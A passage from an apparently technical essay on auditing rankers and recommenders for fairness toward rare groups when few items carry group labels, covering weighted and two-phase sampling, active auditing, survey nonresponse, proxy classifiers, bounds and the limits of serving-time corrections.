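Dropping the unlabelled items harmed the estimates most by far, and it consistently overstated unfairness, including on the book data. The choice between the two sampling designs mattered much less. Weighted sampling estimated exposure better, including on the TREC data, and ranked the synthetic systems by exposure more accurately. But uniform sampling estimated the absolute difference better, probably because that measure counts all of the top 30 places equally, while weighted sampling concentrates on the first few and leaves fewer labels for the rest.

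The paper's printed estimator for uniform sampling leaves out the division by the inclusion probability, so anyone who copied it at a 10% labelling rate would get every share about ten times too small. The small errors in the results suggest that the experiments included this division.

### Where the estimates are not unbiased

Kırnap and colleagues describe their estimates of fairness metrics as unbiased. This is true of a group's share and exposure, which are sums over items, but not of the absolute or squared differences they calculate from those shares.

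Suppose each group holds 15 of the top 30 places, and the auditor labels three of the 30 items at random. A group's estimated share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The estimate is correct on average, at one half, but any single estimate will be off by at least 17 percentage points, and by 24 points on average, so the audit will show a large difference from one half when the true difference is zero.

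This is the same upward bias that Lum and colleagues prove for summaries of the gaps between groups. An auditor can avoid most of it by averaging the estimated shares over many queries and taking the absolute difference only at the end, but gaps that favour different groups in different queries will then cancel out. For a squared difference, the auditor can subtract an estimate of the sampling variance, as with the variance between groups.

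The synthetic groups were also equal in size, and even women authors held about a quarter of the places in the book data, so none of these tests covers a rare group. If a top 30 contains one subgroup item and the auditor labels a random 10% of its items, the estimated share is 0% nine times out of ten and 33% the rest of the time. These estimates average out to the true share, but the auditor learns almost nothing from a single ranking. With a subgroup of 0.2%, as at Google, only about one in 170 top-30 lists would contain a labelled subgroup item at the same labelling rate.

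### Weights for pairs

An audit of pairwise accuracy needs the group of both items in a pair, so the relevant probability is the chance that both get labels. If the auditor decides on each item separately, this is the product of the two inclusion probabilities, and the weights grow quickly:

| Chance that each item gets a label | Weight of one item | Weight of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
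| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |

The product rule fails if choosing one item changes the chance of choosing another. If an auditor labels exactly two of five items at random, each item has a 40% chance of being labelled, but each pair has a 10% chance, not the 16% that the product rule gives. In the bucket design of Kırnap and colleagues, the product is exact for two items in the same bucket. For items in different buckets it is too high by a factor of *m*/(*m* − 1), which hardly matters unless the budget is tiny.

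Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, study this problem for averages over pairs, such as the AUC. They warn that multiplying the weights usually inflates the variance severely in samples of realistic size. One of their remedies is to divide by the total weight of the labelled pairs instead of the known number of pairs, so that an unusually heavy pair raises both the numerator and the denominator. A weighted pairwise accuracy already does this. Their other remedy is to give every item a minimum chance of selection by mixing 70% of the targeted probability with 30% of a uniform one. With labels for 5% of items, every item then has at least a 1.5% chance, which caps the weight of a pair at about 4,400. Without this minimum, an item with a 0.1% chance could produce pairs with weights in the hundreds of thousands.

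They also show that the best items to label for a pairwise measure are those where a wrong guess would most change the item's average result across all its possible partners. These are not necessarily the items whose labels are hardest to predict.

In a recommender, the auditor can keep weights low by labelling the most popular items. Suppose 1,000 popular items account for half of all appearances in the clicked pairs. If the auditor labels all of them, about a quarter of the pairs have two labelled items and a weight of 1, assuming popular items pair up no more often than chance. The auditor can spend the rest of the budget labelling a random sample of less popular items, which is still necessary because the ranker may treat them differently.

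### Finding a rare group in two phases

Unlike these designs, two-phase sampling makes subgroup members easier to find, because it uses an inexpensive model to decide where to look. The model first flags items that probably belong to the subgroup. People then label a sample of the flagged items and a sample of the unflagged ones, and weights correct for the uneven selection. The model only directs the labelling, because using its unchecked guesses as labels would carry its mistakes into the audit.

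Suppose 2,000 of a million items belong to the subgroup. The model flags 10,000 items, including 1,600 members. The other 400 members are among the 990,000 unflagged items. The auditor can afford 5,000 labels and uses 4,000 of them on flagged items. This finds about 640 members, compared with about 10 from a random sample of 5,000 items.

The unflagged items cause the difficulty. The auditor labels 1,000 of them, so each counts as 990 items. About two times in three, the sample contains none of the missed members, and the estimated size of the subgroup is around 1,600. If it contains exactly one, the estimate rises to about 2,590, and that item carries 38% of the subgroup's weight. By the earlier approximation for unequal weights, the 641 labelled members are then as informative as about seven equally weighted ones. If the ranker's accuracy is 64% for the flagged members and 40% for the one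 extra item, the estimated accuracy for the whole subgroup drops to 55%.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give a formula that explains why. Their method starts from a model's guess *f* for every item and uses the labels to correct it:

estimate = average over all items of [ *f* + (*y* − *f*) · *L* / π ],

where *L* is 1 if the item has a label and 0 otherwise. It remains unbiased however poor the guesses are, but each item adds variance in proportion to

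(*y* − *f*)² · (1/π − 1).

A correct guess adds nothing, while a wrong guess about a flagged item, which has a 40% chance of being labelled, adds 1.5. A missed group member among the unflagged items adds 989, about as much as 660 wrong guesses about flagged items.

Finding the most members is therefore a different goal from estimating the size of the subgroup:

| Design for 5,000 labels | Flagged items labelled | Unflagged items labelled | Members found | Standard error of the subgroup's estimated size |
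|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 50 | 4,950 | 10 | 630 |
| Mostly flagged items | 4,000 | 1,000 | 640 | 630 |
| Mostly unflagged items | 780 | 4,220 | 126 | 330 |

The design that finds 64 times as many members as a random sample estimates the subgroup's size no more precisely. The split in the last row is close to the best for estimating size, and it puts 84% of the labels on items that the model rates as unlikely to be members. The 640 members are useful for auditing the ranker, but they give a precise result only for members that the model can identify. The auditor should report that result separately from the noisier estimate for the whole subgroup.

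Reducing the number of members the model misses helps more than reducing its false alarms. Cutting missed members from 400 to 100 would halve the error from the unflagged items. The auditor can often do this by lowering the threshold for a flag or adding a middle tier of doubtful items.

Zrnic and Candès use a continuous version of the same idea, with a separate labelling probability for each item. On data from opinion polls, the census and protein research, it saved more than 80% of the labels in some cases. Their default rule for yes-or-no labels needs care with rare groups, because it makes the chance of a label proportional to the model's uncertainty. An item with a 1% chance of membership is therefore 50 times less likely to be labelled than one with a 50% chance. The ideal ratio under the variance formula is only about seven, because the best labelling probability is proportional to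 the square root of the expected squared error.

The model's uncertainty scores may also be wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor scores can make the estimates very noisy and the intervals wide. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address this by learning from the data how strongly the labelling should follow the scores. A model trained on few examples of a subgroup is especially likely to make confident errors about its members, so an auditor of a rare group has good reason to give every item a generous minimum chance of being labelled.

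### Active auditing

In active auditing, the auditor chooses each new observation based on the earlier ones. Yan and Zhang (2022) began this line of research with *Active Fairness Auditing*, in which a regulator can send examples to a company's classifier and see its decisions. The regulator tracks the "version space", the set of all models that would have given the same answers so far. The audit can stop once every model in that set has nearly the same gap between groups.

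This approach can also protect against manipulation. A random sample may measure the gap accurately, but the company can later change its decisions on examples the regulator never sent. In a case that Yan and Zhang construct, this shifts the true gap by up to 50 percentage points without contradicting any of the company's earlier answers. An audit rules this out if all the models consistent with those answers have similar gaps. A platform could manipulate an audit in a similar way by improving the ranks of the items it knows the auditor has labelled.

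Yan and Zhang assume that the regulator knows each example's group and that neither group is rare. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* also starts from a pool already sorted by group. Each query contains one example from every group and reveals only the differences between the model's decisions, much as a mixed pair shows only which item the ranker put higher.

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, extended the method to language models with a tool called BAFA, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor. It estimates the difference between two groups' AUCs, and works as follows:

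1. It sends the audited model a small random sample of texts, balanced by group and outcome, and records the scores.
2. It trains two small language models to reproduce those scores within a set tolerance. One makes the gap between the groups as large as it can, and the other makes it as small as it can.
3. It takes the two gaps as the ends of an interval and their midpoint as the estimate.
4. It sends the texts on which the two small models disagree most, usually 16 at a time, and repeats the process until the interval is narrow enough.

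The team tested BAFA on a hate-speech classifier, which they had deliberately biased to create a gap of about 0.14, and on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that they asked to infer people's occupations from short biographies. The gap there was between 0.02 and 0.045. The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error down to 0.02:

| Method | Hate-speech classifier | GPT-4.1-mini |
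|---|---|---|
| Stratified random sampling | 5,956 | 1,748 |
| Stratified sampling plus the two small models | 457 | 512 |
| BAFA | 144 | 340 |

BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling for the classifier and five times fewer for GPT-4.1-mini. The middle row shows that most of this reduction came from the two small models. Active selection of the texts reduced the number of queries by a further factor of about three for the classifier and 1.5 for GPT-4.1-mini.

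These counts also depend on knowing the true gap, which let the researchers see when the error had fallen far enough. A real auditor has only the interval to go by. The interval contained the true gap in at least 95% of rounds for the classifier but in only 33% to 37% for GPT-4.1-mini, though it usually missed by about 0.01. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when the small models differ from the audited one. They also report results for a looser error limit of 0.05, but these mean little for GPT-4.1-mini, because an auditor who reported no gap would have been within 0.05 without sending a query.

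The savings do not carry over directly to ranked items. In BAFA, the group of every text is known and the auditor pays for each score, whereas a platform that audits its own ranker already has the scores and pays for the group labels. The small models would therefore have to predict group membership instead of scores, which may be much harder. A text contains most of the information a language model needs to imitate another model's score, but a video may contain no evidence of its maker's religion. An outside auditor who pays for both scores and labels could save on the scores.

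BAFA's method for choosing its next query is more useful. An auditor of ranked items can calculate the largest and smallest gaps consistent with the labels so far, then label the items that account for most of the difference between those two values. A video that appears in 500 clicked pairs, 300 of them in the wrong order, could change the result far more than one that appears in two pairs.

But always labelling the items at the top of such a list would give the others no chance of selection. Zrnic and Candès avoid this in the sequential version of their method. The auditor updates the model as labels arrive but still chooses at random whether to label each item, and records the probability of labelling it. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) adapts the approach to a fixed collection, such as a platform's catalogue, and uses the known features of all the items at every step.

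## Can the audit speak for items without a label?

An auditor who chooses which items to label knows each item's chance of selection and can weight the results accordingly. When the labels come from a voluntary survey, the auditor has to work out how the people who answered differ from those who didn't. The auditor can instead use a model to infer the missing labels, but its errors badly distort the results when the subgroup is rare.

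### Who answers the survey

*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring algorithms with data that candidates volunteer, uses three standard statistical terms for missing labels. Labels are "missing completely at random" if disclosure is unrelated to a person's group or other characteristics, a situation the paper describes as nearly impossible. They are "missing at random" if disclosure depends only on features the auditor can see, such as education. They are "missing not at random" if, even among people with the same visible features, disclosure still depends on their group or on how the system treats them.

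Suppose users clicked 1,000 videos by subgroup makers, and popular makers answer the survey more often than little-known ones:

| | Popular makers | Little-known makers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on subgroup videos | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Ranker's accuracy | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Share of clicks with a label | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Labelled clicks | 100 | 25 | 125 |

If the ranker's accuracy for items outside the subgroup is 80% regardless of maker, the true gap is 20 points. But four fifths of the labelled subgroup clicks went to popular makers, so the audit measures 66% accuracy for the subgroup and a gap of 14 points.

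Reweighting fixes this case. The platform knows which makers are popular and which answered, so it can estimate the two disclosure rates and give each labelled click a weight of 1/0.20 = 5 or 1/0.05 = 20. Each kind of maker then counts for 500 clicks, and the estimate returns to 60%.

The weights assume that subgroup makers disclose at the same rate as equally popular makers outside the subgroup. If subgroup makers disclose half as often at both levels of popularity, the audit will estimate the subgroup at half its true size. The accuracy estimate will still be correct, because every subgroup weight is wrong by the same factor.

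The problem is worse when disclosure depends on how well the ranker treats people. Suppose the ranker's accuracy is 70% for half of the clicks on little-known makers and 30% for the other half, and the makers it serves badly trust the platform less. If 8% of clicks are labelled in the better-served half and 2% in the other, the average is still 5%, so the weights don't change. But accuracy on the labelled clicks for little-known makers is now 62% instead of 50%. The reweighted estimate for the subgroup is 66%, and the gap is back to 14 points. The auditor couldn't detect this error from the labelled data alone. Finding it would require labels from people who declined to answer, for example by following up a random sample of them more persistently.

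LinkedIn tried to reweight its Self-ID answers in this way but rejected the method. Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected estimates had the right direction, but that their size was hard to get right and each AI system under test would have needed its own model of who responds. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) describes a similar problem in health care, where self-reported data on race and ethnicity often have many non-random gaps.

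Missing labels matter less for some decisions. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, hid labels from models trained on US census survey data and checked whether the audit then recommended a different method of reducing unfairness. It did in 37.3% of comparisons. But the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons when he kept every label and reran the audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sampled data. Tomar therefore wants auditors to publish this full-label baseline next to their results. However, he always measured the gaps between groups with complete labels, so his finding does not apply to an auditor who has to measure them from volunteers.

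### Guessing which items belong to a rare group

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of subgroup items and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That sounds accurate, but when the subgroup is 0.2% of a million items, most of the flags are wrong:

| | Subgroup | Rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 988,020 | 988,220 |

The classifier flags about 1.2% of items, and only 15.3% of those belong to the subgroup. Suppose the ranker's accuracy is 50% when users click a subgroup item and 67.8% when they click another item, a true gap of 17.8 points that matches Google's relative gap of 35.6%. If accuracy is also 67.8% for the wrongly flagged items, accuracy for all flagged items is 0.153 × 50% + 0.847 × 67.8%, or about 65.1%. The audit would then measure a gap of only about 2.7 points.

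Detecting a gap that small takes about 43 times as many pairs. But the classifier flags about six times as many clicks as there are real subgroup clicks, so the audit needs roughly seven times as much traffic as one with true labels. The same classifier would be good enough for a subgroup that makes up 30% of items, because about 97% of its flags would be right and the measured gap would be 16.6 points.

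Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, prove a general limit on this error for two groups:

error ≤ true gap × ( share of flagged items outside the subgroup + share of unflagged items inside it ).

In the example, this is 17.8 × (0.847 + 0.0002), or 15.1 points, the same amount that disappeared. The limit holds if, within each true group, the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the decisions under audit. Because the error grows with the true gap, Zhu and colleagues advise trusting inferred labels only when the classifier is accurate and the true gap is small. Auditors seldom know in advance whether the gap is small, and it is large in the cases that most need an audit.

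They also use the COMPAS data to show how misleading the results can be. When they guessed defendants' race from their last names, they measured gaps of about 0.02 where the true gaps were above 0.10. The guesses also made random forest models look fairer than decision trees, when the opposite was true.

Inferred labels can also exaggerate a gap. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) cites earlier studies of mortgage lending in which using inferred race tended to overstate the true gap. One explanation is that location is related to both race and lending decisions. A white applicant in a mostly Black area is more likely than other white applicants to be misclassified as Black, and may also be more likely to be refused a loan. The limit from Zhu and colleagues' simple case doesn't apply here, because the classifier's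 mistakes are related to the decisions.

### Adjusted counting

If the auditor knows how often the classifier errs, it is possible to correct the count of flagged items. The flagged share is a mix of caught members and false positives, which gives

subgroup share = ( flagged share − false positive rate ) / ( true positive rate − false positive rate ).

In the example, this is (1.178% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.2%, the true share. The method is called adjusted classify and count. For a rare group it is extremely sensitive to the false positive rate, as the next table shows for an auditor who assumes a rate of 1%:

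| Actual false positive rate | Flagged share | Estimated subgroup share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.98% | −0.02% |
| 1.0% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| 1.2% | 1.38% | 0.42% |

A difference of 0.2 percentage points doubles the estimate or makes it negative. If the auditor measures the false positive rate on 5,000 labelled items from outside the subgroup, sampling error in that rate alone gives the estimated share a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, nearly as large as the share itself. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the subgroup's share would take about 300,000 labelled items.

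The accuracy gap is easier to correct, because the correction mainly depends on the share of flagged items that are real members. If the auditor checks 500 random flagged items, the estimate of that share will be about 15.3%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Dividing the measured gap of 2.7 points by 0.153 gives about 17.8 points. The division also increases a standard error of 1 point to 6.5. The result is wrong if the ranker treats wrongly flagged items differently from the rest.

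Platforms know the error rates exactly if they add the errors themselves. To protect survey respondents, LinkedIn randomly changes 5.26% of their answers before using them, spreading the changes evenly over the other five categories of race and ethnicity. About 1.05% of the people in any one category end up in each of the others. If a category contained 0.2% of respondents, only about 15% of the people recorded in it after the changes would belong there, as with the classifier above. But because LinkedIn sets the rate, an auditor can subtract the expected number of false entries without estimating how common they are. The estimate for such a small category would still be noisy because the number of changed answers varies randomly.

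### A correction for each query

A classifier's error rates can differ between the whole collection and the results of one search. Jaenich and colleagues give the example of a hiring platform where some candidates have disclosed their ethnicity. Error rates measured on all those candidates may not hold for the people who appear when a recruiter searches for a particular job.

Their solution is to measure the errors again for every query:

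1. Train a classifier on one set of labelled items.
2. Keep a second labelled set, the correction pool, separate from it.
3. Run the recruiter's query on both the unlabelled collection and the correction pool, using the same search engine.
4. Use the labelled results to learn how the classifier behaves on items that match this query.
5. Apply that correction to the unlabelled results to estimate each group's share.

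Retraining the classifier for every query would be expensive, but the correction takes only a few milliseconds.

The researchers tested this on 6.5 million English Wikipedia articles and 97 queries from the 2022 TREC Fair Ranking task. The articles had known labels for geographic location, gender and the age of their topic. The researchers hid the labels of half the articles and trained a simple classifier on 500 articles per group. They then estimated each group's share of the top 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 results, and used these estimates to calculate a fairness score that compares each group's share of the results with its share of all relevant articles.

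The best method, KDEy, uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no guesses. It learns the spread of probabilities typical of each group, then finds the mix of groups that best reproduces the spread among the unlabelled results. The table gives the average error in the fairness score with 10,000 articles in the correction pool:

| Attribute | Counting the classifier's guesses | Copying the shares from the labelled results | KDEy |
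|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic location | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.132 |
| Gender | 0.068 | 0.305 | 0.037 |
| Age of topic | 0.173 | 0.213 | 0.129 |

KDEy's errors were between a quarter and nearly a half smaller than those of plain counting. A larger pool barely improved its estimates of the group shares, even with 3.25 million articles, which is encouraging for platforms with few labels. When the researchers compared a single group with all others, such as articles about Africa with the rest, KDEy still had the smallest errors, but most of the differences from plain counting were too small to be conclusive.

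A version of adjusted counting that also used probabilities did worse than plain counting in some tests, with an error of 0.285 for age of topic. Jaenich and colleagues suspect that each query returned too few labelled articles to estimate the error rates well. Having too few labelled items also makes adjusted counting unreliable for a rare group.

The experiment imitates only one kind of disclosure bias. The researchers limited the number of labelled articles per group, so the mix of groups among labelled articles differed from the true mix, as it would if some groups disclosed less often. They did not make popular or well-ranked members of a group more likely to have labels, and they acknowledge not modelling self-selection. If only well-known engineers disclose their ethnicity, a search of the correction pool will return well-known engineers, and the correction will reflect how the classifier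 behaves on them. The method also gives no confidence intervals.

Another problem is that the method estimates group shares, while the audit needs pairwise accuracies. An auditor could adapt it by estimating the subgroup's share separately among clicks the ranker ordered correctly and those it ordered wrongly, then calculating the accuracy from the two. But with a subgroup of 0.2%, both shares would be so small that slight errors in either would make the calculated accuracy unreliable.

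### What two separate datasets can establish

Sometimes the auditor has no group labels for the platform's own items. The platform has outcomes and a few clues to group membership, such as surname and postal area, and a census has the same clues together with people's groups. Kallus and colleagues prove that, without strong assumptions, an auditor cannot determine the gap between groups from these two datasets, even with unlimited data, unless the clues perfectly predict either the group or the outcome.

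Suppose there are 100 clicks on videos by makers with the same surname and postal area. The ranker ordered 60 of the pairs correctly, and census data imply that 20 of the clicks were on subgroup videos. If all 20 of those pairs were ordered correctly, the ranker's accuracy was 100% for the subgroup and 50% for the rest. If none were, its accuracy was 0% for the subgroup and 75% for the rest. The true gap therefore lies somewhere between 75 points against the subgroup and 50 points in its favour.

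In general, if a share *a* of the pairs is correct and a share *s* belongs to the subgroup, the share that is both lies between

max(0, *a* + *s* − 1) and min(*a*, *s*).

The range narrows when the clues are strong. If 98 of the 100 clicks were on subgroup videos, the subgroup's accuracy would have to be between 59% and 61%. Clues this strong are unusual for a rare group. If the subgroup's share of each set of clicks is smaller than both the share of correct pairs and the share of wrong pairs in that set, its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

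Two case studies by Kallus and colleagues show that stronger clues to race give more informative bounds. One used county and income as clues in 14,903 mortgage applications. The bounds always contained the true gap in approval rates but were too wide to exclude zero. The other examined an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for 4,891 patients. It used genetic data, which were strongly related to both race and the right dose, and the bounds were narrow enough to show that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who did.

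Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, take a similar approach for a bank that knows its customers' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity. They combine the bank's data with census data on occupation and ethnicity, generate many possible populations that fit both, and calculate the gap in each. The range of these gaps contained the true gap in all 25,000 simulated audits.

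They also propose using the average of the possible gaps as a single estimate. Over thousands of simulated populations, its errors averaged −0.002 but had a spread of 0.151, or about 15 percentage points. An auditor has only one population to study, so it is little help that the errors cancel out across many. The method has so far handled only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

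### Adding a small labelled set

A few true labels can narrow the range considerably. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, assume that the auditor has an estimated probability of membership for everyone and true labels for a small subset. They calculate the gap in two ways. Let *b* be the probability that the clicked item belongs to the subgroup, and let *f* be 1 if the ranker ordered the pair wrongly and 0 otherwise:

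- weighted gap = Σ*bf* / Σ*b* − Σ(1 − *b*)*f* / Σ(1 − *b*)
- regression gap = covariance of *f* and *b* / variance of *b*

The weighted gap counts each click partly toward both groups, in proportion to the probabilities. The regression gap is the slope of the line that best predicts errors from *b*, so it estimates how much the error rate would rise from an item that is certainly outside the group to one that is certainly in it.

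The weighted gap and the regression gap can be very different for a rare group. With the classifier from earlier, *b* is 15.3% for flagged items and 0.02% for the others, and the ranker's accuracy is 65.1% and 67.8% respectively. The weighted gap is 2.4 points and the regression gap is 17.8. If the ranker underrates only real members, the true gap is 17.8 points. But the ranker may respond to the same clues as the classifier, such as a video's topic, and underrate every flagged item equally. In that case the true gap is 2.4 points, and the unlabelled data can't distinguish this case from the first.

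Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true value lies between the two numbers if two differences have the same sign. In this example, members must have more errors on average than non-members with the same estimated probability, and items with higher probabilities must have more errors on average than other items from the same true group. The auditor can check both conditions on the labelled subset.

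They tested the method on models that predict voter turnout in six southern US states, comparing Black voters with others. Each test used 150,000 people, of whom 1,500 had true labels. The bounds contained the true gap every time, allowing for sampling error, and almost always showed which group was worse off. On average, they were 3.8 times narrower than the bounds from Kallus and colleagues' method, which does not use the labelled subset.

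The 1,500 people were a random sample, so the test did not include disclosure bias. The sample also included many Black voters. If the subgroup made up 0.2% of the population, a sample of that size would contain about three members, far too few to check either pattern.

Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, also rely on a random labelled sample, but they know every patient's group and are missing some medical outcomes. Filling in those outcomes with a model roughly halved the variance of their fairness estimates in two real audits. The estimates are guaranteed to be right in large samples, even if the model is poor, because investigators choose at random which cases doctors label. This guarantee does not hold for a voluntary survey, because people choose for themselves whether to respond.

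### Three weak guesses

Zhu and colleagues propose a method that needs no true labels. It uses three inaccurate classifiers and works out their error rates from how often they agree. Suppose two groups are equally large and each classifier is right 70% of the time. If the classifiers' mistakes are independent, any two of them will agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. An auditor who sees 58% agreement can work backwards to 70% accuracy and then correct the measured gap. With three classifiers, the auditor can use the full pattern of agreement to work out group sizes and error rates even when they are unequal.

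Each classifier's output must carry some information about group membership, and the classifiers' mistakes must be independent among items with the same true group. Independence is hard to achieve if they all rely on surnames or similar training data. Suppose a subgroup makes up 0.2% of items, and each of three classifiers correctly flags 90% of its members and wrongly flags 1% of other items. If their mistakes are independent, 99.9% of the items that all three flag are members. But if all three wrongly flag the same 0.1% of items outside the subgroup, perhaps because the makers of those items have unusual surnames, the figure drops to about 59%.

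Zhu and colleagues prefer weak classifiers partly because they reveal less about individuals. They obtained good estimates on the COMPAS data with classifiers that were only 68.85% accurate. The privacy benefit is limited, however, because the auditor has guesses from three classifiers for each person. If the two groups are equal in size and the classifiers make independent mistakes, three such classifiers are right about 92% of the time when they all agree.

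### When both labels in a pair are guesses

A comparison of mixed pairs depends on the groups of both items. If the classifier's mistakes on the two items are independent, and users click either item equally often, the gap shrinks by the same factor as before, from 17.8 points to 2.7. This happens because most of the pairs classified as mixed are really same-group pairs. The problem is worse for same-group pairs, because when both items have flags, the chance that both belong to the subgroup is only 0.153², or about 2.3%.

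Independence is a strong assumption for items in the same ranking. LinkedIn relies on it in its "listwise outcome test", which checks whether candidates turn out to be more relevant than the person ranked just above them, and whether this depends on the two people's groups. Since LinkedIn has only probabilities of group membership, it weights each neighbouring pair by the product of the two people's probabilities. If both have a 50% chance of belonging to the subgroup, the pair counts as half a mixed pair. But a search may bring together people from the same community, so that either both might belong to the subgroup or neither, and the pair would never be mixed.

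Osoba and colleagues used this test on a system that ranks members and found no significant evidence that it placed historically marginalised groups too low. They had merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group to get enough pairs. They also checked the calculation on 40,000 artificial queries, and it recovered the correct values almost exactly. But they had made race unrelated to the outcomes in those data, so this check tested the encrypted arithmetic and not the independence assumption. They compared the probabilities with survey answers, which come only from members who chose to respond.

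The other methods also become harder to use with pairs. Elzayn and colleagues' bounds apply directly to overall accuracy, where only the clicked item's group matters. For mixed pairs, the auditor would have to adapt the proof and check its conditions on pairs with two known labels. In the earlier example with 5% coverage, only about 100 of the ten million clicked pairs were mixed and had two known labels. Kallus and colleagues' bounds would become wider still. If each item has a 20% chance of being in the subgroup, the chance that both are could be anything from 0% to 20%. In Ramineni and colleagues' method, describing two items instead of one would raise the number of combinations from 8 to 64. Zhu and colleagues' approach would need three guesses for each item, and the six guesses could not share mistakes.

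An auditor who has confirmed labels for some subgroup items can avoid most of these problems by using the earlier shortcut, which counts unlabelled items as non-members. Leaving out the items that the classifier flags would cut the share of hidden members among the remaining unlabelled items from about 0.2% to 0.02%. The audit would still describe only the confirmed members, so any bias in who disclosed their membership would remain.

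## Why do serving-time corrections fail when most items have no label?

A platform that corrects live results has to recognise every subgroup member that appears in a list, whereas an auditor can learn about the subgroup from a sample. Serving-time corrections are attractive because they leave the ranker unchanged. The platform adjusts the scores or the order just before the user sees the results, so the same component works with any model. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, give another reason from their work at LinkedIn. Many companies apply business rules after the model has scored the candidates, for instance to remove people who already work for the recruiter's company, and these rules could disrupt an earlier correction.

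### Three corrections and the labels they need

Group thresholds come from work on classifiers by Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016). The platform chooses a separate cut-off for each group so that the groups have equal error rates. In the earlier loan example, a single cut-off turned away 30% of the reliable borrowers in one group and 60% in the other. The bank could lower the second group's cut-off until it turned away only 30% of that group's reliable borrowers too. A feed could use group cut-offs in the same way to decide which items enter its top ten. A labelled sample is enough to find the cut-offs, but applying them requires knowing the group of every applicant or item.

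Minimum shares reserve places for a group. FA*IR (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) derives the minimum from an imaginary lottery in which each place goes to the protected group with probability *p*. A list fails if the lottery would put so few group members near the top at most 10% of the time. For *p* = 40%, a list needs at least one member in the first five places, two in the first nine and three in the first twelve. In one of the paper's real examples from XING, a German job platform, a search for economists returned a woman followed by nine men, which passes at the fifth place but fails at the ninth. A search for copywriters returned its only woman in seventh place, so it fails at the fifth.

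The method builds a list that passes by filling each place with the best remaining candidate, unless that would put the list below the minimum number of group members. In that case, it takes the best remaining member. It needs a group label for every candidate. It also needs enough members, or the lower part of the list may fall below the minimum.

Geyik and colleagues use a simpler minimum. A group with target share *p* must hold at least *p* × *k* of the first *k* places, rounded down. LinkedIn set *p* to the group's share of the candidates who matched the recruiter's search, so if 30% of them were women, women had to hold at least three of the top ten places and six of the top twenty.

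A score bonus adds a fixed amount to the score of every subgroup item. In *Representation Online Matters*, a study of the image platform Pinterest, Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023) call this the basic approach but warn that bonuses become a maintenance burden if engineers tune them only once.

| Correction | Labels needed to set it up | Labels needed for each query |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | A sample with known outcomes | The group of every item |
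| Minimum share | Enough to choose the target | The group of every item near the top, and enough known members to promote |
| Score bonus | A sample with known outcomes | The members; other items need no label |

### How low coverage defeats them

The case against serving-time corrections has four premises:

1. The correction moves an item because of its group.
2. The system must therefore recognise the subgroup's items when the query arrives.
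3. Labels identify only a small share of those items.
4. Nothing else available at that moment identifies the others reliably.

Most members therefore stay where the ranker put them. Beutel and colleagues assert this for Google's recommender without working through it, but simple arithmetic shows how strong the conclusion is.

The bonus needs the fewest labels, but it barely narrows the gap when labels cover a random 5% of items. In the earlier illustration of Google's 35.6% gap, accuracy in mixed pairs was 50% when the user clicked the subgroup item and 67.8% when the user clicked the other one. Even if the bonus raises accuracy for labelled subgroup items to 67.8% and does not lower it for other items, accuracy for the whole subgroup is 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 67.8%, or 50.9%, and the relative gap is still about 33%.

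| Members with a label | Subgroup's accuracy | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 35.6% |
| 5% | 50.9% | 33% |
| 50% | 58.9% | 15% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 3% |

Labels would have to cover about 90% of members to match the 2.6% gap that Google reached by retraining the model.

The bonus can also hurt subgroup members who have no label. If 20 of 100 candidates belong to the subgroup and only one of them has a label, lifting that one by 50 places pushes about ten of the other 19 down one place.

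A platform can completely correct a list with group thresholds only if every item in it has a label. If 5% of items have labels and items are labeled independently, the chance that all ten items in a list have one is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. Real labels may cluster. In the extreme case, one list in twenty would be fully labeled and the rest would have no labels, so the platform could correct the labeled lists completely, but 95% of lists would still go uncorrected.

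A minimum share fails differently, because the platform may know too few members to meet it. Suppose a rule requires two members in the top ten, and the same 100 candidates include 20 members. On average one member has a label, and in 74% of such lists fewer than two do, so the platform cannot meet the rule with known members. Lists that were already fair can also appear to break the rule, because unlabelled members are counted as outsiders. When a top ten contains two members, both are labelled only once in 400 times. Otherwise the platform may promote a labelled member over an unlabelled one to fix a shortage that does not exist.

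Applying the rule only to labelled items, by swapping them among the places they already hold, avoids such mistakes but achieves very little, because only about 9% of top tens contain at least two labelled items to swap.

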